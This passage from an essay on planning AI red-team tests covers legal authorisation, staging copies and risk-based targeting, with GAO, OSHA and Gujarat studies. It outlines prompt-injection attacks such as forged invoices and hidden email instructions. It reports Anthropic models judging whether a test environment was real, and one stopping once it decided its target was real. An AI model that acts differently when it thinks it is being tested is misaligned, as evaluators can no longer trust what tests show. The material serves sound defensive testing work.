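A company can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. The invoice product may run on a rented model, read a mailbox that another firm hosts and send payments through a bank. Each of those firms could treat the test as a crime or a breach of contract. The contract should therefore permit the test and state which systems the red team may attack, what it must leave alone and whom to call if something goes wrong. If the permission lasts a year, the supplier can agree to the test without learning its date.

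Leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, according to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, and researchers who ignore the terms risk a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with security researchers, announced a standard safe harbour for organisations to use for AI testing. CyberScoop reports that it builds on earlier protections for conventional security research, including a US Justice Department policy. A safe harbour can remove much of a researcher's legal risk, but it binds only the company that offers it. That company can't promise that its model supplier won't sue, or consent for a customer whose data the researcher comes across.

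Public authorities in the European Union have a firmer legal basis for unannounced testing. Regulation 2019/1020 governs market surveillance, the policing of products on sale. Article 14(4) lets authorities carry out unannounced on-site inspections (European Union, 2024). It also lets them acquire product samples, "including under a cover identity", and inspect and reverse-engineer those samples to find breaches of the law. Article 74 of the EU AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems and allows authorities to use both powers remotely. An official could presumably open a customer account under a false name and examine a chatbot remotely.

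Amendments to the Act in 2026 gave the same powers to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and products whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (Council of the EU, 2026). If the hypothetical company rents its models from another firm, a national authority would normally supervise its products instead.

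Under the EU AI Act's *Article 75a*, the AI Office may use its powers before it opens an investigation, but it must notify the provider once it opens one. It can therefore buy access under a cover identity first and reveal itself later. An inspection can start without warning, but during it the AI Office must tell the provider what it is investigating and why.

It is less clear how far the cover-identity power extends to red-teaming. The provision covers acquiring, inspecting and reverse-engineering samples, but does not mention attacking a running service. Taking a toaster apart affects only that toaster, whereas an attack on a chatbot runs on the provider's computers and could reach other customers' data. An official could argue that sending the chatbot hostile messages is a form of inspection, but a provider could dispute this. The power also doesn't help with products that outsiders can't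 buy, such as a company's internal email assistant.

### Substitutes for a live attack

When a live attack is too dangerous or nobody can authorise it, the red team can attack a staging copy, a separate version of the product with invented data. This protects users and lets testers try destructive attacks. But the copy may lag behind the live product. The people who would respond to a real attack are also probably not watching the copy, so the test gives little evidence about whether anyone would notice a real attack.

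A copy can also differ in its safeguards. In the tests that went wrong, Anthropic left out the filters and monitoring it uses on its public models, because it wanted to measure what the models themselves could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. If so, anyone who judged the public product by these tests would have overestimated its danger.

The model may also recognise a copy as a test. One of Anthropic's models noticed signs that it was on the real internet but concluded that it wasn't, partly because it thought a system dated 2026 had to be staged. The newest of the three models stopped after concluding that its target was real. These were separate incidents, not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a model may behave differently in a copy depending on whether it believes the copy is real.

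Test accounts on the live product avoid several of these problems. The red team creates fictional customers and attacks only their data, while the real model, filters and staff remain in place. To check whether one customer can see another's records, testers can set up two accounts and try to read the second account's records from the first. This method will still miss failures that arise only in real data, such as a record so old that the access rules don't apply to it.

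The red team can also let an attack run on the live product but make the last step harmless. For example, it could send the invoice product a forged bill that directs payment to an account the company owns. The product, its filters and the people who approve payments would all face a realistic attack, and the company would lose nothing if it succeeded. Someone in treasury would have to know about the account and so join the control group. The test also can't show whether the bank would have stopped a payment to a stranger, because the money never leaves the company.

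## Ranking targets with a formal risk assessment

The test list shows the red team what it could attack, but it still has to pick 40 of 8,000 targets. One method is to give every target a risk score and start with the highest. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, calculates risk from three factors, which GAO sets out in its 2019 review of airport tests. Threat is how likely an adversary is to attack, judged from intent and capability. Vulnerability is how likely the attack is to succeed if someone attempts it. Consequence is the harm a successful attack does. The usual way to combine them is to multiply:

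risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a criminal will try to commit fraud through the invoice product this year. The attempt would have a 30 per cent chance of success and would cost the company $2 million if it worked. The risk is 0.5 × 0.3 × $2 million = $300,000 a year. This is the average loss over many such years, not the exact loss in any one of them, and the company can use it to compare the invoice product with other products.

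### Estimating the factors for an AI product

To estimate threat, the red team can ask who would gain from an attack and what they would need. Anyone who can email a PDF can attack the invoice product, and a successful attacker gets money. An attack on the internal search tool requires an employee's login. Logs of past attempts and reports of attacks on similar products help turn these impressions into a number, although a log that shows no attacks may only mean that nobody recognised them. Some failures have no attacker, such as a chatbot giving an honest customer bad advice. For those, threat is the chance that the situation arises.

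Evidence about vulnerability can come from earlier tests of the product, from tests of other products with the same filter, or from automated prompts. The estimate has to cover the whole deployed system. If a hidden instruction works on the model 60 per cent of the time and staff stop half of the resulting payments, vulnerability is 0.3. The estimate also has to account for repeated attempts. An attack that works on 5 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), provided the attempts are independent and nobody blocks the attacker. The red team therefore has to decide whether "an attack" means one message or a whole campaign, and use the same meaning when it estimates threat.

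Consequence is often the easiest factor to put an upper limit on, because a product can do only what its permissions allow. If the invoice product can pay out at most $2 million before the accounts team checks the books, a theft can't exceed that amount. Injuries and exposed medical records are harder to assign a dollar value, so the red team may prefer to record them in a separate column instead of inventing one.

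A team that distrusts such precise figures might score each factor from 1 to 5, but multiplying those scores can badly distort the ranking. If 1 stands for a 1 per cent chance of attack and 5 for a 50 per cent chance, an attack scored 5 is fifty times as likely as one scored 1 but counts only five times as much.

### Five products and one uncertain guess

Suppose the red team scores one target in each of five products. It has tested the invoice product and the customer chatbot, so it has some evidence of how vulnerable they are. It has never tested the other three and guesses a vulnerability of 0.2 for each. The last two columns of the table show the annual risk with that guess and with a guess of 0.8.

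| Product and failure | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Risk if untested = 0.2 | Risk if untested = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice product pays a forged bill | 0.5 | 0.3 (tested) | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Coding assistant inserts an attacker's code | 0.3 | untested | $3,000,000 | $180,000 | $720,000 |
| Email assistant sends private data to an outsider | 0.6 | untested | $1,000,000 | $120,000 | $480,000 |
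| Customer chatbot reveals other people's orders | 0.9 | 0.5 (tested) | $200,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Search tool shows staff confidential files | 0.1 | untested | $500,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

With the lower guess, the invoice product ranks first and the coding assistant second. With the higher guess, the coding assistant ranks first, the email assistant second and the invoice product third. A red team that can run only two tests would therefore test the email assistant instead of the invoice product if it switched to the higher guess, even though the products haven't changed.

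The coding assistant ranks above the invoice product if its vulnerability exceeds one third, and the email assistant does if its vulnerability exceeds one half. The red team therefore only needs to know whether each assistant is above its threshold, but even that may be a guess for a product nobody has attacked. The two guesses could also be wrong in different directions. If the true figures are 0.2 for the coding assistant and 0.8 for the email assistant, the email assistant should rank first.

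Part of the ranking is the same with either guess. The search tool comes last, and it would still come last if every attack on it succeeded, because its risk would then be only $50,000. Testers can therefore use scoring to rule out a target whose vulnerability is unknown if the threat and the consequence are both small enough.

A red team that tests targets in the order the table ranks them is making a risk-based selection, DHS's term for a decision based mainly on the risk assessment. In a risk-informed selection, other factors may count as well. The team might skip the invoice product because it tested it last month and the finance department has not yet fixed the flaw, or move the chatbot up because it switched to a new model yesterday. This looser standard suits a table full of guesses. But if nobody records what part the risk assessment played, almost any choice can be called risk-informed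 afterwards, a problem GAO found in two reviews of covert testing.

### Nuclear smuggling tests at the border

GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2014) examined a unit of US Customs and Border Protection whose staff tried to smuggle radioactive material past the agency's own officers. The unit ran 144 such operations in eight years. DHS policy required agencies with limited resources to make risk-informed decisions, and the unit's written procedure called for it to consider intelligence reports and risk assessments when choosing sites.

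In practice, officials said they chose sites mainly by size and traffic, management requests and the results of earlier tests. They had no risk assessment that set priorities among materials, places and detection equipment. GAO thought the tests might be neglecting the worst dangers. Most tests used radiological material of the kind that could go into a dirty bomb, and only one or two a year used a stand-in for the highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. Road checkpoints, which are generally 25 to 100 miles inside the border, made up about 5 per cent of the sites but received 31 per cent of the tests. GAO also found no clear link between the choice of sites and the detection technology installed there.

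The unit may have had good reason to test checkpoints so often. Tests there kept finding weaknesses for five years, and following up earlier results was one of the unit's stated reasons for choosing a site. But without a comparison of the risks at checkpoints and at ports, neither officials nor GAO could show whether checkpoints deserved nearly a third of the tests.

Border officials said they had no risk assessment they could use. Another DHS office had studied the risk of nuclear smuggling through different entry points and was willing to share its information, but the border officials thought it might not apply to their choice of sites. The hypothetical company could easily have the same problem. Its legal department might have ranked all 200 products by the damage a privacy breach would do, but that ranking wouldn't show which integration an attacker would use.

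DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to base its testing priorities on a risk assessment. The unit then worked with intelligence officials and others on a "threat matrix" for seaports. The matrix lists the countries from which illicit nuclear shipments are most likely to come and the kinds of cargo that can mask radiation. Officials use it to identify high-risk ports, and in November 2016 they gave GAO documents showing that it had influenced where they tested. A company could build a similar matrix for its AI products by listing which outsiders can send text to each product and which file types could hide an instruction.

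### Airport tests chosen by judgement

Security Operations, one of TSA's two testing offices, did not use the agency's risk assessment to choose what to test. In that assessment, TSA scores possible attacks on each kind of transport every year for threat, vulnerability and consequence. The 2016 edition included 20 scenarios that terrorists could carry out through expedited screening, the lanes where pre-approved passengers keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. Security Operations tests whether screeners follow procedures, and GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios the office used in fiscal year 2017 involved such a lane. In that test, someone tried to carry the parts of a non-metallic bomb through in a carry-on bag.

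The contrast is hard to interpret because GAO had to leave details of the risk assessment out of its public report. Readers cannot tell how highly TSA scored those 20 attacks or whether many of them were variations on one idea. A single well-designed test might cover several. But GAO also found that the items Security Operations smuggled through checkpoints did not reflect the threats in the assessment, so the mismatch went beyond the choice of lane.

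Security Operations officials said they relied mainly on professional judgement about which procedures, such as pat-downs, screeners tend to skip or get wrong. They also drew on earlier test results, unclassified news reports and requests from TSA's leaders, but did not consult intelligence agencies. They defended this approach by saying their tests were supposed to cover the full range of screening procedures, because the office wanted to know whether screeners were following all of them.

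That is a reasonable aim, and a risk ranking would serve it poorly. If the hypothetical company tested only its five most dangerous failure modes, it might never learn that staff had stopped reviewing the chatbot's complaints. But the two aims are compatible. GAO replied that a risk-informed approach would let managers balance breadth against risk. Security Operations could have kept testing pat-downs while using more of its 30 scenarios in the expedited lanes.

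TSA's other testing office, Inspection, did consult the risk assessment, but its officials found that it could lack the detail a tester needs. It might identify a bomb at a checkpoint as a serious risk without specifying the type of device or whether the attacker would hide it in a laptop. Inspection used current intelligence to fill in such details. An AI risk assessment will often be just as vague. An entry that rates hidden instructions in email as a high risk helps a red team choose the email assistant, but the team still has to work out whether to put the instructions in the message, an attachment or a calendar invitation.

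Inspection officials also said that unforeseen events often shaped their choices, because the most urgent threats arrive without warning. An annual assessment will miss some of these. If someone publishes a new way around a popular filter, the red team should try it on the company's products without waiting for next year's scores.

Most fundamentally, they did not find vulnerability useful for choosing scenarios, because the purpose of the tests is to find vulnerabilities. An office that already knew where they were would have less need to test. The five-product table supports this point, since the order of the top three depends on numbers that only a test could supply. Inspection relied mainly on threat and treated consequence as a minimum requirement, choosing only attacks that would kill people if they were real.

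The company could do something similar by leaving out vulnerability and multiplying only threat and consequence. The invoice product would then score $1,000,000, the coding assistant $900,000, the email assistant $600,000, the chatbot $180,000 and the search tool $50,000. This ranking doesn't depend on guessing how vulnerable untested products are, although threat and consequence still involve a lot of guesswork.

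Inspection did give vulnerability some weight. Officials said they would generally not use scarce tests on a weakness that TSA already knew well. The border unit followed a similar rule and used announced tests to examine the known limits of its equipment. A red team's existing knowledge of a target's vulnerability can therefore be a reason not to test it as well as a reason to test it. If everyone acknowledges a serious flaw in a product, repairing it is more urgent than running another unannounced test.

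### Why GAO wanted the reasons in writing

GAO accepted that Inspection chose its tests in a risk-informed way, but criticised the office's work plans. The plans listed the likelihood of a threat among the criteria but did not explain how staff treated vulnerability and consequence. Security Operations had not recorded its reasons for choosing scenarios in any of its general guidance or plans. Its officials thought they did not need to, because they reviewed test results often enough to see which procedures needed attention.

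DHS guidance requires agencies to make the assumptions behind risk decisions transparent, and GAO also had practical reasons for wanting them written down. Written reasons would let an outsider check whether the tests took proper account of risk, and would give future managers a baseline if they wanted to change the method. If an official leaves without recording his reasoning, his successor may not know whether he omitted the expedited lanes on purpose or by accident.

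A red team should keep records even when a threat is urgent. An entry such as "We moved the coding assistant ahead of the invoice product on 3 March because of a newly published attack that works on the same model" takes less than a minute to write. The entry should also give the scores at the time and the name of whoever made the decision. Someone can later check whether the products with high scores failed more often, or whether the team kept making exceptions for products whose managers complained. Only the control group should be able to read these notes until the tests are over, because the notes identify the next targets.

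TSA agreed to all nine of GAO's recommendations, and by 2020 it had changed how it chose tests and how it ran them. In April 2019, according to GAO, TSA introduced a process that matches the number of test scenarios to how likely it thinks such attacks are. In June, it documented how Security Operations would use several risk assessments to choose scenarios. A September memorandum explained how Inspection considered threat, vulnerability and consequence.

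Tying the number of scenarios to likelihood is better than ignoring the risk assessment, but likelihood is only one of the three factors. Unless something else corrects for this, a rare attack that could kill hundreds of people would get fewer scenarios than a common one that could kill a few. An AI company that copied the rule would test its chatbot most, because strangers attack it constantly, even though a successful attack does little harm.

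TSA also concluded that its existing results, from both headquarters and local testers, were not reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it started Index Testing, a programme that tracks detection rates over time using specially trained teams and standard test items at a selection of airports. TSA documented how it chose the airports and the day and time of the tests.

GAO marked all nine recommendations as implemented, meaning that TSA had done what it agreed to do. Neither GAO's follow-up on TSA nor the one on the border unit reports whether the new method found more serious weaknesses than the officials' judgement had. Finding out whether risk scores pick better targets requires field evidence.

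### Factors that move together

GAO complained that officials were not using risk assessments enough, but some risk analysts think that assessments built on the multiplication formula deserve much less trust. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk consultant and one of the most persistent critics, objects in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) that the formula makes no adjustment for correlations among its factors. Multiplying three averages gives the right average risk only if the factors vary independently.

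The invoice product shows how large the error can be. Suppose that on one working day in five it pays the company's biggest suppliers, and staff are so busy that they approve almost anything. On those days, vulnerability is 0.9 and a successful theft costs $8 million. On the other four days, vulnerability is 0.15 and a theft costs $500,000. The averages are 0.3 and $2 million, the same as in the table. An attack on a random day costs an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × $8 million + 0.8 × 0.15 × $500,000 = $1.5 million. With a threat of 0.5, the annual risk is $750,000, two and a half times the figure in the table.

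A criminal who knows the payment schedule will not choose a day at random. If he always attacks on the busy day, the annual risk rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × $8 million = $3.6 million, twelve times the original estimate. The red team can avoid this mistake by listing the busy day and the quiet day as separate targets, but only if it knows that they differ.

Cox also argues that risks estimated with the formula cannot simply be added together, and that ranking them does not show how best to spend a defensive budget. For example, if the email assistant and the chatbot can leak the same customer database, adding their risks may count one loss twice. If the two highest-ranked products share a filter, the red team may learn more by testing one of them and then a lower-ranked product with a different filter.

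### Attackers who adapt

Cox's deeper objection is to estimating threat at all. An intelligent attacker pursues a goal and changes plans as he learns, so a fixed probability for each attack can be ambiguous or wrong. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with invented examples. In one, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker sees the ranking, avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, and avoids the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. He chooses the third, so neither of the attacks the experts ranked highest happens.

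Brown and Cox argue that keeping a company's ranking secret is not enough, because the attacker can do his own research. Suppose plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or split the same money between both and reduce the deaths from either to 200,000. The formula favours protecting against B, since a rational attacker who knew only these odds would choose it.

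If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, then six times in ten he learns that it will and uses it. The other four times, he learns that it won't and tries A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Protecting only against B saves an average of 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while spreading the money saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The better choice therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the formula omits. Brown and Cox acknowledge that concentrating on B would be right if his research could change the odds only slightly.

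This objection is especially strong for AI products, because attackers can research them so easily. Someone planning to attack a public chatbot can open an account and try hundreds of messages. If he knows which model the invoice product uses, he may be able to rent the same one and practise on it. He cannot practise on the accounts team in this way, so the human part of the defence is harder to research.

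Past data can mislead too. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, 46 per cent of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11 per cent of type B attacks, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. But elite attackers made most of the A attacks and ordinary ones made nearly all the B attacks. B was the easier attack for both groups. Elite attackers succeeded 91 per cent of the time with B and 50 per cent with A, while ordinary attackers succeeded 10 per cent of the time with B and 5 per cent with A. Pushing attackers towards B would therefore roughly double their success rate. A company's logs could mislead in the same way. If skilled criminals attack the invoice product and amateurs attack the chatbot, the chatbot will look safer than it is.

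### What the critics leave standing

These examples prove that the formula can give the wrong answer, but not how often it does, because Brown and Cox made up the numbers. Ezell, a risk analyst who had defended the approach with several colleagues, complained that toy examples did not prove the alternatives would work at the scale of real terrorism analysis. He also said that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have.

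Both replies are correct, but the first does not settle the practical question, because a method that sometimes misleads may still be better than choosing by habit or by which manager asks most insistently. Brown and Cox answer that nobody has shown the formula to produce better results than chance. They also cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that expert forecasts of what foreign powers and political leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses. That evidence applies mainly to threat, which requires a prediction about people, and is less relevant to consequence, where a red team can look up how much money a product can pay out.

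The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a more moderate position. It recommended that DHS use the three factors while "fully appreciating the complexity involved with each term" in the case of terrorism. The Council wrote risk as a function of the factors, f(T,V,C), which leaves open how an analyst should combine them. It also wanted DHS to develop social science expertise and use it in its risk analyses, which makes sense if the hardest part of the calculation is predicting what people will do.

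Cox proposes instead working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. The five-product table shows how much difference this can make. Suppose one criminal can attack any of the products, knows their vulnerabilities (0.2 for the untested ones) and gains whatever the company loses. An attack on either the invoice product (0.3 × $2 million) or the coding assistant (0.2 × $3 million) would bring in an average of $600,000. The email assistant comes next, at $200,000.

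If a test leads to a repair that cuts the invoice product's vulnerability to 0.05, its annual risk under the formula falls from $300,000 to $50,000. But the criminal attacks the coding assistant instead, and the company's expected loss from the attack is still $600,000. Repairing only the coding assistant would not reduce that loss either. If the company brings both vulnerabilities down to 0.05, the criminal's best remaining target is the email assistant, and the expected loss falls to $200,000. A red team that accounted for the criminal's choice of target would therefore test the invoice product and the coding assistant as a pair.

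Nobody could do this analysis properly for 8,000 targets, and real criminals are less flexible than the one in the example. A fraudster who forges invoices may not know how to exploit a coding assistant. The red team could use the simple formula to discard targets that would matter little under any plausible guess, then study how attackers might move among the few dozen that remain. When the team cannot estimate what an attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend considering all plausible probabilities and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In the five-product example, the team would include the 0.8 column in the comparison even if 0.2 seems the better guess.

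The objection about adaptation does not apply to every AI failure. Brown and Cox accept conventional risk assessment for natural hazards and engineered systems, which do not adapt to the defender's plans. An honest customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot about refunds is closer to that case. He has not studied the company's defences or waited for a busy day, so the company can estimate from ordinary records how often such mistakes happen. Fixing one product also will not lead him to cause trouble in another.

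## Whether risk scores pick better targets than judgement or chance

Brown and Cox's examples show how a risk score can go wrong, but the hypothetical company also needs to know how well scores work in practice. A search of AI research papers posted since 2025 found no study that compared targets chosen by risk score with those chosen by testers' judgement or by lottery. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) advises AI red teams to go after the vulnerabilities with the highest risk and likelihood of exploitation, because there are many possible attacks and few testers. That is a good reason to rank targets, but it doesn't show whether testers would find more by following a ranking than by relying on an experienced tester's judgement.

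The closest evidence comes from factory and workplace inspections, and from software security, where analysts score flaws and can later check which ones criminals used.

### Officials' choices and random visits in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that economists began in 2009 with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at 480 randomly chosen industrial plants, with another 480 as a comparison group (*Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*, 2018). It had to assign the extra inspections at random, while its officials went on choosing which plants received the ordinary ones.

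Doubling the inspections raised compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, the plants most likely to face action, than the visits officials chose. The regulator usually took no action after an inspection, but was more likely to act if it had measured pollution at more than five times the limit. When officials chose, half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest could get ten.

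Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They built a model of how officials choose plants and how plants respond, used the experiment to set its main parameters, and simulated what would happen if officials could not choose which plants to inspect. The experiment itself supports the finding that chosen inspections cut pollution more, but the factor of three depends on the model.

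About 18 per cent of the plants did not complete the final survey, mostly because they had closed. The share was similar in both groups, so the missing plants probably did not distort the comparison much.

The study is good evidence that judgement can beat chance even when it is based on poor information. It found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. But the officials did not use a formal risk score, so the study cannot show whether one would have done better.

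An AI red team would also start with less experience of its targets. The Gujarat plants had received an average of 1.2 inspections each in the year before the experiment. With 40 tests a year for 200 products, the company would average 0.2 tests per product, a sixth of that rate.

### Injuries at American workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the millions of workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that chose workplaces to inspect by a simple score, their past injury rate. Of the workplaces surveyed each year, it put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, software picked a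 random subset for it to inspect.

These draws let Johnson, Levine and Toffel compare similar workplaces that did and did not come up for inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) reports that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent.

They then used machine learning to build better scores from each workplace's location, industry, size, credit record, earlier inspections and several years of injuries. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have if nobody inspected it. Another predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent. If OSHA had sent the same number of inspectors to the workplaces where the second model predicted the largest reduction, it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. Choosing workplaces with the first model could have prevented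 nearly as many.

Some of the gain may come simply from using injury counts instead of injury rates. In 2008, a workplace made the primary list if it had at least 11 injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. A workshop with 40 workers and five such injuries has a rate of 12.5, so it qualifies. A factory with 1,000 workers and 80 injuries has a rate of 8, so it goes on the secondary list. If an inspection prevents 9 per cent of injuries at either, it prevents 0.45 injuries at the workshop and 7.2 at the factory. The workshop's place on the primary list is also partly luck, because two fewer accidents would have put it on the secondary list.

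The same mistake is easy to make with AI products. A chatbot that gives harmful advice in 1 per cent of a million conversations does so 10,000 times, while an internal tool that fails in 10 per cent of 1,000 conversations fails 100 times. A score based on the failure rate would put the internal tool first.

OSHA never used the new scores, so the doubling is an estimate of what would have happened if it had. Johnson and colleagues guarded against hindsight by fitting their models to half the workplaces and checking them on the other half. In an online appendix, they report similar gains when they built the models from the lists for 2001 to 2006 and applied them to later years. One weakness is that employers supplied the injury counts, although the effect of inspections remained when the researchers left out workplaces that OSHA had cited for bad record-keeping.

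However, the comparison is between two kinds of score, with a lottery added to the cruder one. It shows that a score built from good data can greatly outperform a simple ranking by past injuries, but not that the better score would have beaten experienced inspectors who were free to choose their own targets.

### Scores for software vulnerabilities

Software security has scores for both severity and likelihood. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using characteristics such as whether an attacker needs a login and how much data is at stake. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the CVSS base score does not measure the chance that anyone will exploit the flaw in a given period. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that chance with a statistical model fitted to records of past attacks. Each day it updates the probability that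 attackers will use a given flaw within the next 30 days.

Researchers can check such scores against the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) looked up the EPSS scores that flaws had received before they entered the catalogue, with up to 43 months of scores for each. Fewer than 20 per cent of the flaws had ever scored above 0.5, and 275 of them (22.4 per cent) had no EPSS score before attackers were known to be using them.

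The study concludes that EPSS may not reliably predict exploitation. The missing scores support that conclusion, since nobody can rank a flaw that has no score. The low scores are weaker evidence, because a low score can still be useful for ranking. If attackers use only one flaw in 1,000 in a typical month, a flaw with a 5 per cent chance is fifty times as likely as average to be used and belongs near the top of the list. A team with 40 tests needs to know how many of the 40 highest-ranked flaws are later exploited, whether or not any scored above 0.5.

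In a fair check, the choice must also rest only on what people knew at the time. *Ties at the Top* counts a flaw as a success only if it enters the catalogue after the date of the choice, and leaves out flaws already listed. But the listing date does not show when attacks began. If a flaw's EPSS score rises because criminals are already using it, and the agency lists the flaw a week later, the score will look like a better forecast than it was.

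Severity scores can also depend on who assigns them. *Ties at the Top* cites earlier work by Wunder and colleagues, who found that different evaluators applied CVSS inconsistently. The company can check for this with little effort by having two people score the same 50 targets independently.

Coarse scores also produce ties. If the red team rates threat, vulnerability and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings, only 30 different scores are possible, so 8,000 targets would average 267 per score. If 100 targets share the highest score, the score gives no basis for choosing which 40 to test, and someone will probably choose out of habit unless the team breaks ties by lottery.

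### What data an AI company would have

OSHA could give a high score to a workplace it had never inspected, because the law required employers to record every work-related injury and OSHA surveyed those injuries at 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year. By contrast, an AI company usually learns of a failure only if somebody tests for it or complains.

The company also has far fewer cases. Johnson and colleagues had 16,141, each a workplace's appearance on a list from which OSHA drew at random. If a fifth of the company's 40 tests a year find a failure, it records eight failures a year. An old rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten failures for each factor in a model, so after five years the company would have enough for four factors. By then, many of the products that failed would have changed or gone.

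AI systems have no equivalent of the software vulnerability catalogue. Software flaws have standard identifiers, which let many companies report attacks on the same flaw. But a hidden instruction that works on one company's email assistant may depend on that assistant's particular model, prompt, filter and permissions. Testers can still use other companies' reports to decide what to try, but the reports are a poor basis for calculating the odds that an attack will work.

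The company could collect something closer to OSHA's injury records by running the same automated prompts on all 200 products each month. This would give it a result for every product, including those its red team has never attacked. It could add user complaints and the number of messages blocked by filters, but it would still need unannounced tests to check whether staff notice an attack.

The company has too little data to train a machine-learning model on its own test results. It would do better to use the judgement of testers who know the products and a simple score built from facts it can look up, such as a product's permissions and who can send it text.

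### How past tests bias a score

More data would not solve the problem if all of it came from the same kind of test. Suppose the red team has run 100 tests on email assistants and found 30 failures, a rate of 30 per cent. It has also run 20 tests on coding assistants, all with attacks that fit in a single message, and found one failure, a rate of 5 per cent.

Now suppose that half the coding assistants have a serious flaw, but the single-message attack finds it only one time in ten. The failure rate would again be 5 per cent. A score fitted to these results would rank coding assistants far below email assistants. If the red team followed the score and ran its next 40 tests on email assistants, about 12 would find failures, which would look like proof that the score worked. The new results would then go into next year's score, and the flaw in the coding assistants would stay hidden. Random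 tests would correct this, provided they also used attacks that could find what earlier tests missed.

The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends OSHA inspectors to many firms that comply fully with the rules. This method also misses dangerous firms that report injuries inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet caused a serious injury. An AI product can likewise have a clean record because its team does not log incidents or because no one has tried to attack it yet.

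Red teams build this kind of bias into their data early. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of AI practitioners, reports that people's goals for a red-team exercise shape the attacks they write, and those attacks shape what they count as success. Some practitioners focused on single exchanges with a model and so dismissed risks that develop over a longer conversation. A company that trained a risk score on their results would have no evidence about those risks, however many single exchanges it added.

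The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other influences on what a red team finds, including its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model has access to tools. It warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. The company should therefore record these conditions with every result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by the testers' expertise, how many took part and whether they worked alone or in teams, and the company could sensibly start by recording these details. An analyst could then tell whether a product that passed five tests had been tested by five experts or by one junior tester who tried the same message five times.

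The definition of success causes a related bias. The Gujarat study measured cuts in pollution and the OSHA study measured injuries prevented, while the vulnerability studies measured only whether attackers used a flaw. If the company counts any forbidden output as a success, its score will favour products that easily produce forbidden output, even if that output does little harm. It could instead count only tests that find a flaw capable of causing a stated amount of harm, but that would leave even fewer successes to learn from.

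### Fast-changing products and attackers who respond

Past injuries help predict future ones because workplaces change slowly. Johnson and colleagues predicted about two thirds of the variation in injuries among uninspected workplaces held back from training, though some of that must reflect workplace size. OSHA relied on injury rates that were two years old, and an AI product that changes every month would change 24 times in that period.

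Some of what a red team learns stays true after the model changes. A product that can pay invoices will probably still be able to next month, and a team that ignored its alerts in May may ignore them in June. The score should keep such facts but discount old results about the model or filter as soon as either changes. EPSS is the better example to follow here because it is updated daily.

The OSHA estimates also assume that workplaces would not behave differently under a new targeting rule. Johnson and colleagues checked this by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cut-off for the primary list. Those just above it were 31 percentage points more likely to get an inspection by the end of the following year. Among workplaces that inspectors did not visit, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries than those below. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a change of a few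 per cent, but they show no sign of a large one.

That is reassuring about workplaces but is weak evidence about criminals. OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year, so managers had little to respond to. Criminals can switch products as soon as a repair blocks them, so last year's attacks may have involved products they have already abandoned.

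Product teams could also respond by gaming the score. If complaints raise a product's score, its team has a reason to stop recording them. The researchers found no sign that employers had underreported injuries to stay below OSHA's cut-offs, but OSHA audited a random sample of the reports and fined employers for errors. A company that relies on its teams' own incident logs should do something similar and avoid telling teams exactly how it calculates the score.

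### When testers should overrule a score

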